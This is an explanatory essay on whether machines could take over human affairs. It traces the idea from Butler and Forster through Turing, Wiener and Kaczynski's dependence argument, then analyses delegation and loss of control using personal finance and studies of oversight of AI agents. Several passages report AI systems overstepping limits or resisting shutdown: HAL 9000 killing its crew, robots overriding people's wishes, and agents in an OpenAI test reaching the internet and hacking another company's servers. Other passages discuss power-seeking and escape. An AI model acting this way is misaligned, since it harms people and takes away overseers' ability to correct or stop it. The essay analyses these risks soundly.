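# Could intelligent machines take over human affairs? Delegation, personal finance and loss of control

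## What would it mean for machines to take over, and where does the fear come from?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical, lasting shift of decisive power over human affairs from people to machines. It could happen in a day or over several decades. Writers have described versions of it since the 1860s, and since the 2010s some scientists and technology executives have treated it as a practical risk. Others find it far-fetched, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

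An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and show the program text, images or practice problems, while an automatic procedure changes the numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and researchers can only partly work them out from the numbers. A model on its own only produces outputs, such as an assessment of whether a woman can afford her rent. An AI agent is a system that also acts for her, for example by logging in to her bank, buying things or transferring the rent.

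Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It requires no ill will or consciousness. For example, an agent told to get a man's monthly bills as low as it can might cancel his home insurance, which follows the instruction but leaves him without cover. A misaligned agent with access to one current account can do only limited damage. People who worry about takeover have in mind systems with far greater reach, or a very large number of ordinary ones.

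The word "takeover" covers two fears that have little in common. One is revolt, in which machines turn on their makers. The other is dependence, in which people rely on machines until they can no longer stop using them. Better security would help against a revolt, but it would do little against dependence, because people hand over control voluntarily, one task at a time, as each handover saves them trouble.

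### Butler, Forster and Čapek

The idea that people might create a rival species is at least as old as Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature in case their descendants endanger humanity. Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, applied the idea to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life in which human choice plays the role of natural selection, since people keep and improve the useful designs. He said people also kept adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

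Butler's machines take over without a fight. People feed them, repair them and build more of them, and every year more people spend their working lives doing so. Butler thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live comfortably, because the machines would still need them to reproduce. He then demanded "war to the death" against every machine. He added that anyone who called this impossible had just proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

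The letter is a joke, but it contains a serious test of who is in charge, namely whether people could still give the machines up. The test is too strict as it stands, because dependence is ordinary and doesn't by itself put machines in charge. People in 1863 could not have given up pumps and ploughs without going hungry, yet those machines did not rule them. Butler gave the argument three chapters in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that he began with this letter. In the novel, a learned author asks whether it would not be safer "to nip the mischief in the bud", and the citizens of Butler's imaginary nation agree to ban machinery.

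*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) shows much more clearly what makes dependence become alarming. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room with buttons for food, music, baths and conversation. Nobody conquered these people. The Committee that runs the Machine abolishes the respirators that once let them visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds because few still wanted to go. Each technician comes to know more about his own duties and less about his neighbour's, until in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

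Then small things go wrong. The recorded music develops a gasping sound and the bathwater begins to smell. People complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaints to another committee, and they eventually get used to the defects. When the beds fail to appear, the officials admit that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Some time later the communication system stops, and the civilisation dies with it.

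People had lost both their way out and their understanding of the Machine years before its first fault. Forster's plot also doesn't depend on the Machine having any plan or purpose. People lose power without anyone gaining it. This is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that power. It can evidently happen without a full takeover.

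The standard story of machine revolt comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers, who rise up and slaughter most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more of themselves. People already depend on the robots for nearly all work before the uprising that audiences remember, and governments have armed the robots.

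### Turing, Wiener and Good

After the Second World War, people who built computers or knew the mathematics behind them took up the idea. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines, once begun, would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. In a radio talk the same year, he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled as a species. Turing did not explain how superior ability would lead to control. He seems to have thought the step obvious, but much of the later argument is about whether one would lead to the other.

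Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, came closer to describing a mechanism. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that a machine may act so fast that its overseers, even if they understand it in principle, grasp what it is doing only after the damage is done. If people cannot interfere once the machine is running, he wrote, they had better be very sure that they gave it the purpose they really have. He was fond of W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive exactly that sum as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener was describing misalignment decades before the word came into use. His point about speed also bears on both fears, because a machine that is too fast to stop is a problem whether or not it tends to resist.

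I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason to expect the change to be abrupt. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much depends on that condition, and on an assumption Good did not defend, that the difficulty of making further improvements never grows as fast as the machines' ability to make them.

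### The dependence argument

The fullest short statement of the other fear reached a wide readership by a strange route. Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, reprints the passage from it that troubled him most. It runs roughly like this:

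1. Computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, so machines do all the work.
2. Society and its problems grow more complex, while the machines grow more intelligent.
3. People let machines make more of their decisions, simply because the machines' decisions bring better results.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become so complex that people are incapable of making them intelligently. At that stage the machines are in effective control.
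5. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

According to the passage, people would "drift" into a position where they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. They would not hand over power on purpose, nor would the machines seize it. In a second scenario, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. The rest of the population, no longer needed as workers, lives at the elite's mercy. Even a kindly elite would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals". Butler had described humanity in the same position in 1863, but with machines as the masters.

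Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote this passage in his manifesto, though Kurzweil's book names him only on the next page. Kaczynski was a mathematician who, according to Time, won a place at Harvard at 16. He taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and later withdrew to a cabin in Montana. From 1978 he mailed or delivered bombs for 17 years, killing three people and injuring 24, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), or 23, according to Time. In 1995 he sent the authorities a 35,000-word essay on the ills of modern society. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* published it, with the FBI's support, in the hope that a reader would recognize the author, and Kaczynski's brother David did. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

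Joy admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", although he had strong personal reasons to ignore it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he thought that calling the man a Luddite did not answer his argument. Joy reasoned as an engineer that complex systems have many interacting parts, so changes to them cascade in ways that nobody predicts, as when doctors' overuse of antibiotics led to resistant bacteria. He also thought that new technologies build up great power, and great danger, through a series of small, sensible steps.

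The manifesto called for destroying industrial society, but the passage doesn't particularly support that remedy. Someone who accepted every step of the argument could just as well conclude that people should keep the machines and preserve the skills and legal powers to overrule them. The argument doesn't depend on its author's crimes, and an argument's origin is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

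The dependence argument got little answer at the time. Joy soon moved on to the danger of robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that copy themselves, and he called for researchers to give up some lines of work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. That may be a reasonable reply about self-replication, but it assumes that people can still oversee the machines. The dependence argument disputes this, because people who can no longer follow the decisions cannot oversee them responsibly. Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is limited reassurance, because Forster's characters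 also got used to depending on machines.

The argument opens by assuming that machines do everything better than people, which is more than it needs to assume. The drift can begin wherever a machine makes one kind of decision better than the person who used to make it, so even something as modest as a savings account can serve as evidence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "people cannot make these decisions" to "the machines are in effective control". Most patients could not perform their own surgery, yet they can compare surgeons' results, ask for a second opinion and refuse the operation. People who can still judge results and change suppliers keep a good deal of control over work they could never do themselves. The argument holds only if people also lose that ability, either because nobody can tell a good result from a bad one or because every available supplier is a machine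 of the same kind.

The last step has a similar gap. Kaczynski wrote as though all machines formed a single system that could only be switched off as a whole. In practice people could withdraw from one area at a time, or replace a bad machine with a better one. But they might not keep the means to do so, as with the abolished respirators in Forster's story. A fallback that nobody uses costs money every year and looks like waste until it is needed.

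### Films, forecasts and researchers

Most people have come across the idea of machine takeover in films, where it nearly always means revolt. In *The Terminator* (1984) the machines are at war with humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after concluding that their willingness to shut it down endangers the mission. A film needs a villain, and usually an ending in which people win. As a result, the scenarios that people find easy to picture are the ones that make a good plot, a distortion the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good story bias".

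Researchers who take the danger seriously mostly worry about a machine's indifference rather than its hatred. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," said the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, though they have nothing against ants. Such a system would not need robot soldiers. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the most destructive people in history were not the physically strongest but got their way with words, and an AI system with internet access could likewise persuade people, raise money and spread copies of itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the drive to dominate is a product of natural selection, and a designed machine need not share it. The usual reply is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost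 any goal, so a system might acquire them without such a drive. Much of the modern case that machines could seize power depends on how strong that reply is.

Some fiction is closer to the researchers' version. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots never disobey, but they follow these orders so thoroughly that they forbid any activity that risks injury, and they drug or operate on people who remain unhappy about it.

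Popular forecasts have tended to run all of this together. A good example is *March of the Machines* (1997) by Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, who held that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover was therefore all but inevitable. He gave several supporting reasons, and they have aged unevenly:

- *Economic incentives will drive automation forward.* This has plainly happened.
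- *Arms races will push armies towards weapons that act with less human direction.* This has happened too, and governments have found the pressure as hard to curb as he expected.
- *Machines will overtake human intelligence.* The publisher's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and 2002 came and went without them. It also promised robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years, a window that stays open until 2047. By late 2026 AI systems outdo nearly everyone at large parts of mathematics and programming, so on intellectual work Warwick was closer to the truth than many of the people who laughed at him.
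- *Machines that change themselves in the direction of a "will to survive" will resist being turned off.* The evidence here is thinner. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. Those agents broke out of their limits, which is serious, but breaking a limit is different from fighting to stay switched on.

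Warwick's conclusion has not come true, and it does not follow from his premises even where they hold. Like Turing, he inferred control directly from greater intelligence. He also readily attributed intentions to machines, and suggested that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had deliberately let the world champion Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. John Durant singled out that passage in his *New Statesman* review of the book and answered the larger thesis: "we use the machines; they don't use us". That was true of computers in 1997, but it does not address Butler's argument that steady use is how the positions come to be reversed.

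V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, writing in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, replied to Warwick that if some machines rebelled, people could turn other machines against them. This is a sensible answer to the threat of revolt, though it leaves people more dependent on machines than before. People today do use AI systems to watch other AI systems.

### Why look at money?

Dependence on machines is easier to study in advance than a revolt by them, because it would have to grow out of arrangements that people are already making. Many of these arrangements are in personal finance. Software already pays bills and invests savings, and in 2026 AI agents began to act on people's accounts. The results are measured in money, so it is often possible to tell whether a machine's decision was good, and there are usually records of who authorised what. Studying personal finance cannot, however,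 show whether an AI system could seize a power grid or an army.

It can help with two narrower questions about delegation, which means giving another party authority over a task while keeping the power to monitor the work, correct it and take the authority back. The first is whether people who delegate their money to software keep that power in practice or only formally. The second is whether millions of small delegations, each made for sound reasons, add up to a large one that nobody decided to make.

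## When does handing over a task become losing control?

Delegation becomes loss of control when people can no longer take the task back. Many real arrangements fall between the two, and they can move towards loss of control without any change in the rules, because people stop using powers they still formally hold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains an influential definition of loss of control. Under this definition, AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only by accepting enormous losses, if at all. The 2025 edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The change matters for the fear of dependence. Under the newer wording,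 people may know exactly how to switch a system off and still have lost control of it if switching it off would ruin them, as in the situation at the end of Kaczynski's argument.

The 2026 report nevertheless sets that case aside. Its chapter on loss of control is about active loss, which a footnote distinguishes from passive loss, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that human control weakens. A later chapter on human autonomy covers part of passive loss. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Most of the causes it lists, such as deception and power-seeking, are also causes of active loss.

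The word "anyone" makes the definition hard to meet. If a household's bill-paying agent ignores its owner, the bank can still freeze the account and the company that runs the agent can shut it down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) interprets the definition as covering only catastrophic cases, so nothing that happens to one household's bank account could qualify. A household example can still show how one principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, loses power over one agent. Whether a whole society could lose control in the same way is a separate question.

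### Five levels of authority

Suppose a woman has an electricity bill of £140 due on the 28th. She could give an AI agent any of five levels of authority over it:

1. *See.* The agent reads her bank account and her bills, and shows her that £140 is due and that she has £310. It has read-only access, so it cannot move money.
2. *Advise.* It suggests paying on the 26th, after her wages arrive, and points out that the bill is £40 higher than last winter's. She makes the payment herself.
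3. *Propose for approval.* It fills in the payment and waits for her to tap "yes".
4. *Act within limits.* It pays any supplier on her list, up to £200 a time, and asks her about everything else.
5. *Act freely towards a goal.* She tells it to keep the household's bills paid and as low as possible. It pays, disputes charges and changes suppliers as it sees fit, and she can read about it afterwards.

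The biggest step is probably from proposing to acting within limits. If the woman ignores her phone for a week, an agent that proposes payments will pay nothing, while an agent that acts within limits will pay everything on the list. The software may be identical in both cases, but her inattention blocks payments in the first and lets them through in the second. A direct debit, which involves no AI, already works like the second.

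Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels of automation for people operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The version in common use since 2000 includes a level missing from the five above, at which the machine acts unless a person objects within a limited time. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is useful because a household might let an agent do all of the analysis without letting it make payments.

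*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Despite the name, an approver is closer to someone whose agent acts within limits than to the woman who taps "yes" to each payment, because the agent contacts the approver only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step. An observer can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission for every step or let a crude one run unattended. Better AI therefore does not by itself move anyone to a higher level, though it does make staying at the lowest level look increasingly like wasted effort.

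### Five tests of control

Whether the woman could take back control depends on more than how much authority the agent has. If she has followed its advice for ten years, she may no longer be able to judge that advice, even though she makes every payment herself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, lists over-reliance as a risk even with Level 1 agents, which have the least autonomy. Another household might let an agent act freely and still be fairly safe if the bank will reverse any payment within a week and somebody reads the log every Sunday.

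Five questions help to show whether someone who has handed her household bills to an AI agent is losing control of them. The first is whether she can see what the agent does. She can't if the log reads "household services, £140" and names no payee. The second is whether she can understand what it does. She may see that the agent has moved her to a new tariff without knowing whether the tariff is any good. Companies that build AI face the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

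Whether she keeps control depends partly on whether she can stop or reverse the agent's action in time. Wiener's point about speed applies here, since a payment may take seconds and she may check only once a week. It also depends on whether she can manage without the agent, for which she would need her passwords, a list of suppliers and due dates, and some memory of how to do the job. Finally, it depends on whether she can hold someone answerable. If the agent pays the wrong company, she bears the loss alone unless somebody has a duty to refund her.

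Some of these failures are more serious than others. A woman who cannot stop the agent has lost control of it, for as long as that lasts. If she can stop it but cannot manage without it, she is in much the same position, because she dare not stop it. Being unable to see or understand the agent's work is less serious in itself, but it could lead her into that position without her noticing. Answerability works through other people, since a company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to keep the log readable and the off-switch working.

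The companion report to the Singapore Consensus gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Several overlap with these tests, including auditability, legibility, interruptibility and traceable identity, but the list has no separate principle for keeping the ability to do the work without the agent. This is a notable gap, because Butler and Forster both warned about losing that ability.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew the line differently in 2018. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they proposed two conditions for "meaningful" human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility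 for it.

Tracing largely overlaps with the tests of understanding and answerability, but tracking adds a requirement that the five tests lack, which is that the system follow its users' reasons. The woman might see, understand and be able to stop an agent that keeps buying the wrong insurance, in which case she fully controls a bad agent. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require that anyone be able to switch the system off or do without it. If it followed its users' reasons faithfully and had a responsible designer, it could count as under meaningful control even if its users could never stop using it. That is defensible for a machine that must act faster than any person could intervene. For household money, or a society's dependence on machines, it leaves people unprotected if they are wrong about whose reasons the system follows, or if the system later changes.

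### Formal and real authority

A person can pass all five tests and still decide almost nothing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, for instance, but senior managers may dominate the board, and those managers often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate will usually do better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse.

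Their model has a principal and an agent who face several options that look alike until somebody investigates. Some of the options are bad enough that nobody should choose blindly. Suppose that the woman's agent proposes her contracts for electricity, broadband and insurance, and that the right choice is worth B to her. By spending time on the question she has a chance E of finding out which choice is right, and the effort costs her g(E). The agent finds out what it needs to know with probability e. The chance that its preferred choice is also hers is α. There are three possible outcomes:

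- With probability E she is informed, and she makes the right choice, worth B.
- With probability (1 − E)e she is uninformed but the agent is informed. She accepts its proposal, which is worth αB on average.
- Otherwise neither of them knows enough, nobody chooses anything, and she gets nothing.

Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Checking a little more raises the first term at a rate of B and lowers the second at a rate of eαB, so the value of extra checking is B(1 − eα). This value shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and as its interests come closer to hers. She should stop checking once a little more would cost more than it is worth.

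Suppose B is £1,000 and checking costs 500E² pounds, so that certainty (E = 1) would cost her £500 worth of time. Setting the marginal cost, 1,000E, equal to the marginal value, 1,000(1 − eα), gives E = 1 − eα. With a mediocre new agent (e = 0.5, α = 0.6), she should check 70% of the time. With an excellent one (e = α = 0.95), she should check about 10% of the time. The table shows this change and then a fall in α to 0.5, which might happen if the company behind the agent began taking commission from suppliers.

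| Situation | She checks | The agent's preference decides | Choices that go wrong | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 70% | 15% | 6% | £545 |
| Trusted agent | 10% | 86% | 4% | £907 |
| α falls to 0.5, her habits stay the same | 10% | 86% | 43% | £521 |
| α falls to 0.5, she adjusts | 53% | 45% | 23% | £613 |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. Real authority passes to the agent between the first row and the second, which leaves her £362 better off, with slightly fewer mistakes. She hands it over because she benefits, not because she is tricked or lazy. This kind of benefit is the strongest reason to expect people to hand over a great deal to good AI agents.

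In the third row, wrong choices rise tenfold, and she ends up worse off than she was with the mediocre agent that she watched closely. Most of her £386 loss comes from the agent having changed sides. Her failure to notice accounts for £91, since even with perfect adjustment she would only get back to £613.

She would notice the problem only if she checked a choice in which the agent preferred something bad for her. At her old rate of checking, that happens in about one choice in 22. If she renews her contracts once a year, she would catch the agent out roughly once in 22 years. If it makes a similar choice every week, she would probably find out within several months. Misplaced trust can therefore last longest in rare, important decisions.

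Even in the third row she still has control, because she could look tomorrow, see the problem and overrule the agent. Rubber-stamping becomes loss of control when she can't go back to deciding for herself, either because checking has become too demanding for her ever to do or because she can check but no longer change the outcome.

Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" to mean handing over formal authority itself, so that the principal cannot overrule the agent. This is much closer to losing control than to ordinary delegation. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can stop it afterwards at a cost. An agent that acts within limits fits this well. If a bad contract loses the woman £40 but would cost her £60 to leave, she will sensibly let the mistake stand.

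"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. They include too many matters to supervise, urgent decisions and oversight divided among several superiors. AI agents can produce all three, because one person may run many agents, the agents work fast, and responsibility for them may be split between a bank, a software company and the customer.

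The model assumes that the woman knows e and α, but in practice she has to estimate them, partly from the checks she is giving up. In the model, people are either fully informed or completely ignorant. A wrong choice also earns her nothing in this version, while a real one can cost her money she never gets back. If each wrong choice cost her £5,000, by the same reasoning she would check even the trusted agent about 34% of the time, so people have good reason to stay more watchful over payments they cannot reverse.

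The figures also hold e fixed. In the full model, the agent is a person who makes less effort when the boss interferes, which gives the boss a reason to hold back. Interference doesn't demotivate software, so a fixed e is probably more accurate for an AI agent than for an employee. Finally, the woman in the model never gets bored or forgets how to do the job.

### Do people keep checking?

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses boredom and forgetting among people who oversee control rooms and other automated workplaces. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, she wrote, and then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens, and skills fade without practice. The operator who has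 to step in will therefore be rusty, in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them.

Bainbridge's argument makes the economists' model much more worrying. In the model, a woman who stops checking can start again with no more effort than before. But if her skills fade while she isn't checking, starting again becomes harder, and a sensible way to save effort may become hard to undo. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

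Experiments support the idea that people watch a machine less carefully once they trust it, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine readings. They missed many more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. Later research found the same weakness in experts, and simple practice did not cure it.

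Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a mistaken suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they felt more favourable towards AI. The report also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of AI support. It cautions that research on AI and lost skills is at an early stage. It also notes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs, varies in size with the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the result.

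The best data on AI agents come from programming, where there is already a record of agents asking people for permission. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of its programming agent, Claude Code. It found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that the figure passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Inside Anthropic, between August and December, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This matches the model's prediction that E falls as e rises.

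Anthropic pointed out that part of the rise may simply be people changing Claude Code's settings to suit themselves, because the defaults at the time required users to approve every action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That looks like contingent delegation, and it means that falling approvals overstate the fall in supervision. However, this kind of supervision depends on users noticing mistakes and being able to undo them. According to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, the study also found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's programming interface appeared irreversible, but payments are often harder to reverse than changes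 to code.

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could mean that users weren't reading the requests, or that nearly all of the requests deserved approval. To find out, the company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

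Anthropic was arguing for one of its own features, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, where a mistake wouldn't hurt them. The model predicts little checking when B is close to zero, so people guarding their own savings would presumably check more. The decline within a single session is harder to discount. A tester might reasonably trust an agent more after 50 harmless requests, but a fall of that size in one sitting looks more like the tiredness that Bainbridge described, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue".

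People still check when a question seems worth their attention. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan is a single decision with large consequences that a programmer can judge by reading it, while permission requests come dozens or hundreds of times a day and are mostly trivial. For household money, this suggests that people would scrutinize a monthly payment plan more closely than separate requests to approve each bill, even though approving each bill looks like closer control.

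From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A second program, instead of the user, now reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. In the company's test, this program caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, so they keep formal authority, but by default a machine does both the work and the routine checking.

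## How much of people's money do computers already manage?

Computers already carry out a large share of ordinary people's bill payments, lending decisions and retirement saving. Most of this runs on fixed rules that are decades older than modern AI. These older systems can do more without approval than the newer, more capable ones. A direct debit takes money from an account without the holder confirming each payment, while most of the AI agents that reached consumers in 2026 need the user's approval before they spend anything.

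### Bills and loans

British companies began collecting payments by direct debit in the 1960s. A customer signs a mandate with a company such as an electricity supplier, which from then on tells the bank how much to collect and when. The trade body UK Finance counted nearly five billion of these payments in 2023, about a tenth of all payments in the country, and roughly nine adults in ten use them.

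On the five levels of authority, a direct debit acts within limits, but the limits are looser than the £200 cap in the earlier example of a bill-paying agent. The customer sets no maximum, and the supplier chooses the amount, normally giving ten working days' notice of a change. Most of the protection comes afterwards, since the customer can cancel through the bank at any time and the bank must refund any payment taken in error. People let a company whose interests differ from theirs take money from their accounts, and this works tolerably well because mistakes are easy to reverse.

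Automated credit decisions fit the five levels less well, because the software works for the lender and the borrower delegates nothing. A typical scoring system uses past loans to estimate the odds that an applicant will repay, then converts the odds into points. Suppose that a score of 600 stands for odds of 30 to 1 and that every 20 points double the odds:

Score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

An applicant with 640 points then has odds of 120 to 1, or about a 0.8% chance of defaulting, compared with 3.2% at 600. The lender sets the cut-off. The computer can accept everyone well above it, reject everyone well below it and send the rest to a member of staff.

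Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989, and the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac automated much of their checking of loan applications in 1995. American households owed more than $18 trillion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a credit score played some part in most of that lending. That total overstates how much lending computers decide, because people still review many of the larger and more unusual applications.

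It can be hard to tell whether a person or a credit score determines a lending decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a lender that nearly always follows the score keeps formal authority over the loan but gives up most of the real authority.

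### Pensions and robo-advisers

The largest handover of savings happened through pensions and required almost no action from savers. Since 2012, British employers have had to enrol most workers over 22 who earn more than £10,000 a year in a pension. At least 8% of a band of their earnings goes into it, including at least 3% from the employer. Workers can opt out within a month and get a refund, but employers re-enrol those who opt out about every three years. By 2023, more than 20 million people were saving this way, nearly nine in ten of those eligible, according to the Department for Work and Pensions.

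Most of them never choose an investment, so their money goes into a default fund. A common American type, the target-date fund, holds mostly shares while the saver is young and moves steadily into bonds as retirement approaches. It might hold 90% in shares for a woman in her thirties and about 50% when she retires. The fund follows that schedule whether or not she ever logs in. Target-date funds held about $4 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the research firm Morningstar.

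*The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, showed how much defaults matter at a large American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. The plan included 86% of people hired after the change, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Most of the later hires in the plan kept both the contribution rate and the fund that the company had picked.

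A default fund comes close to acting freely towards a goal, and the saver didn't state the goal. But a computer isn't really in charge. In Britain, Parliament sets the minimum contribution, the employer picks the provider, and the provider's investment staff design the schedule that the software follows. The pension figures are therefore good evidence that people will let somebody else decide, but much weaker evidence that they trust machines.

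Robo-advisers are closer to delegation to software. A robo-adviser is a service that chooses and rebalances investments by fixed rules, with little or no human advice. The American firms Betterment and Wealthfront opened theirs to the public around 2010. A new customer answers a short questionnaire about her age, income and reaction to losses, and the service turns the answers into a mix of index funds. Many use some version of a standard formula from portfolio theory. In the simplest case, with one fund of shares and one safe asset, it is:

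Share of savings in shares = (μ − r) ÷ (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the expected return on shares above that of the safe asset, σ is how much share returns vary, and γ is the customer's aversion to risk. With an extra return of 5%, a σ of 17% and a γ of 3, she should hold about 58% in shares. If her answers had produced a γ of 6, she would hold 29%. Her allocation therefore depends heavily on γ, which the company worked out from a handful of questions and which she probably never sees. The company also supplies the estimates of μ and σ.

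After that, the service acts within limits. Suppose she invests £10,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the shares rise by 20% while the bonds don't change in value. She now has £7,200 in shares and £4,000 in bonds, so shares make up 64% of the total. Without asking her, the software sells £480 of shares and buys bonds to bring shares back to 60%.

Robo-advisers remain small next to default pension investments, and the large majority of people with automated investments were placed in them by default. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, had about 1.3 million customers and $88 billion of their money in mid-2025, roughly half of it in cash accounts, according to the filing for its stock market listing. That $88 billion was about 2% of the money in target-date funds.

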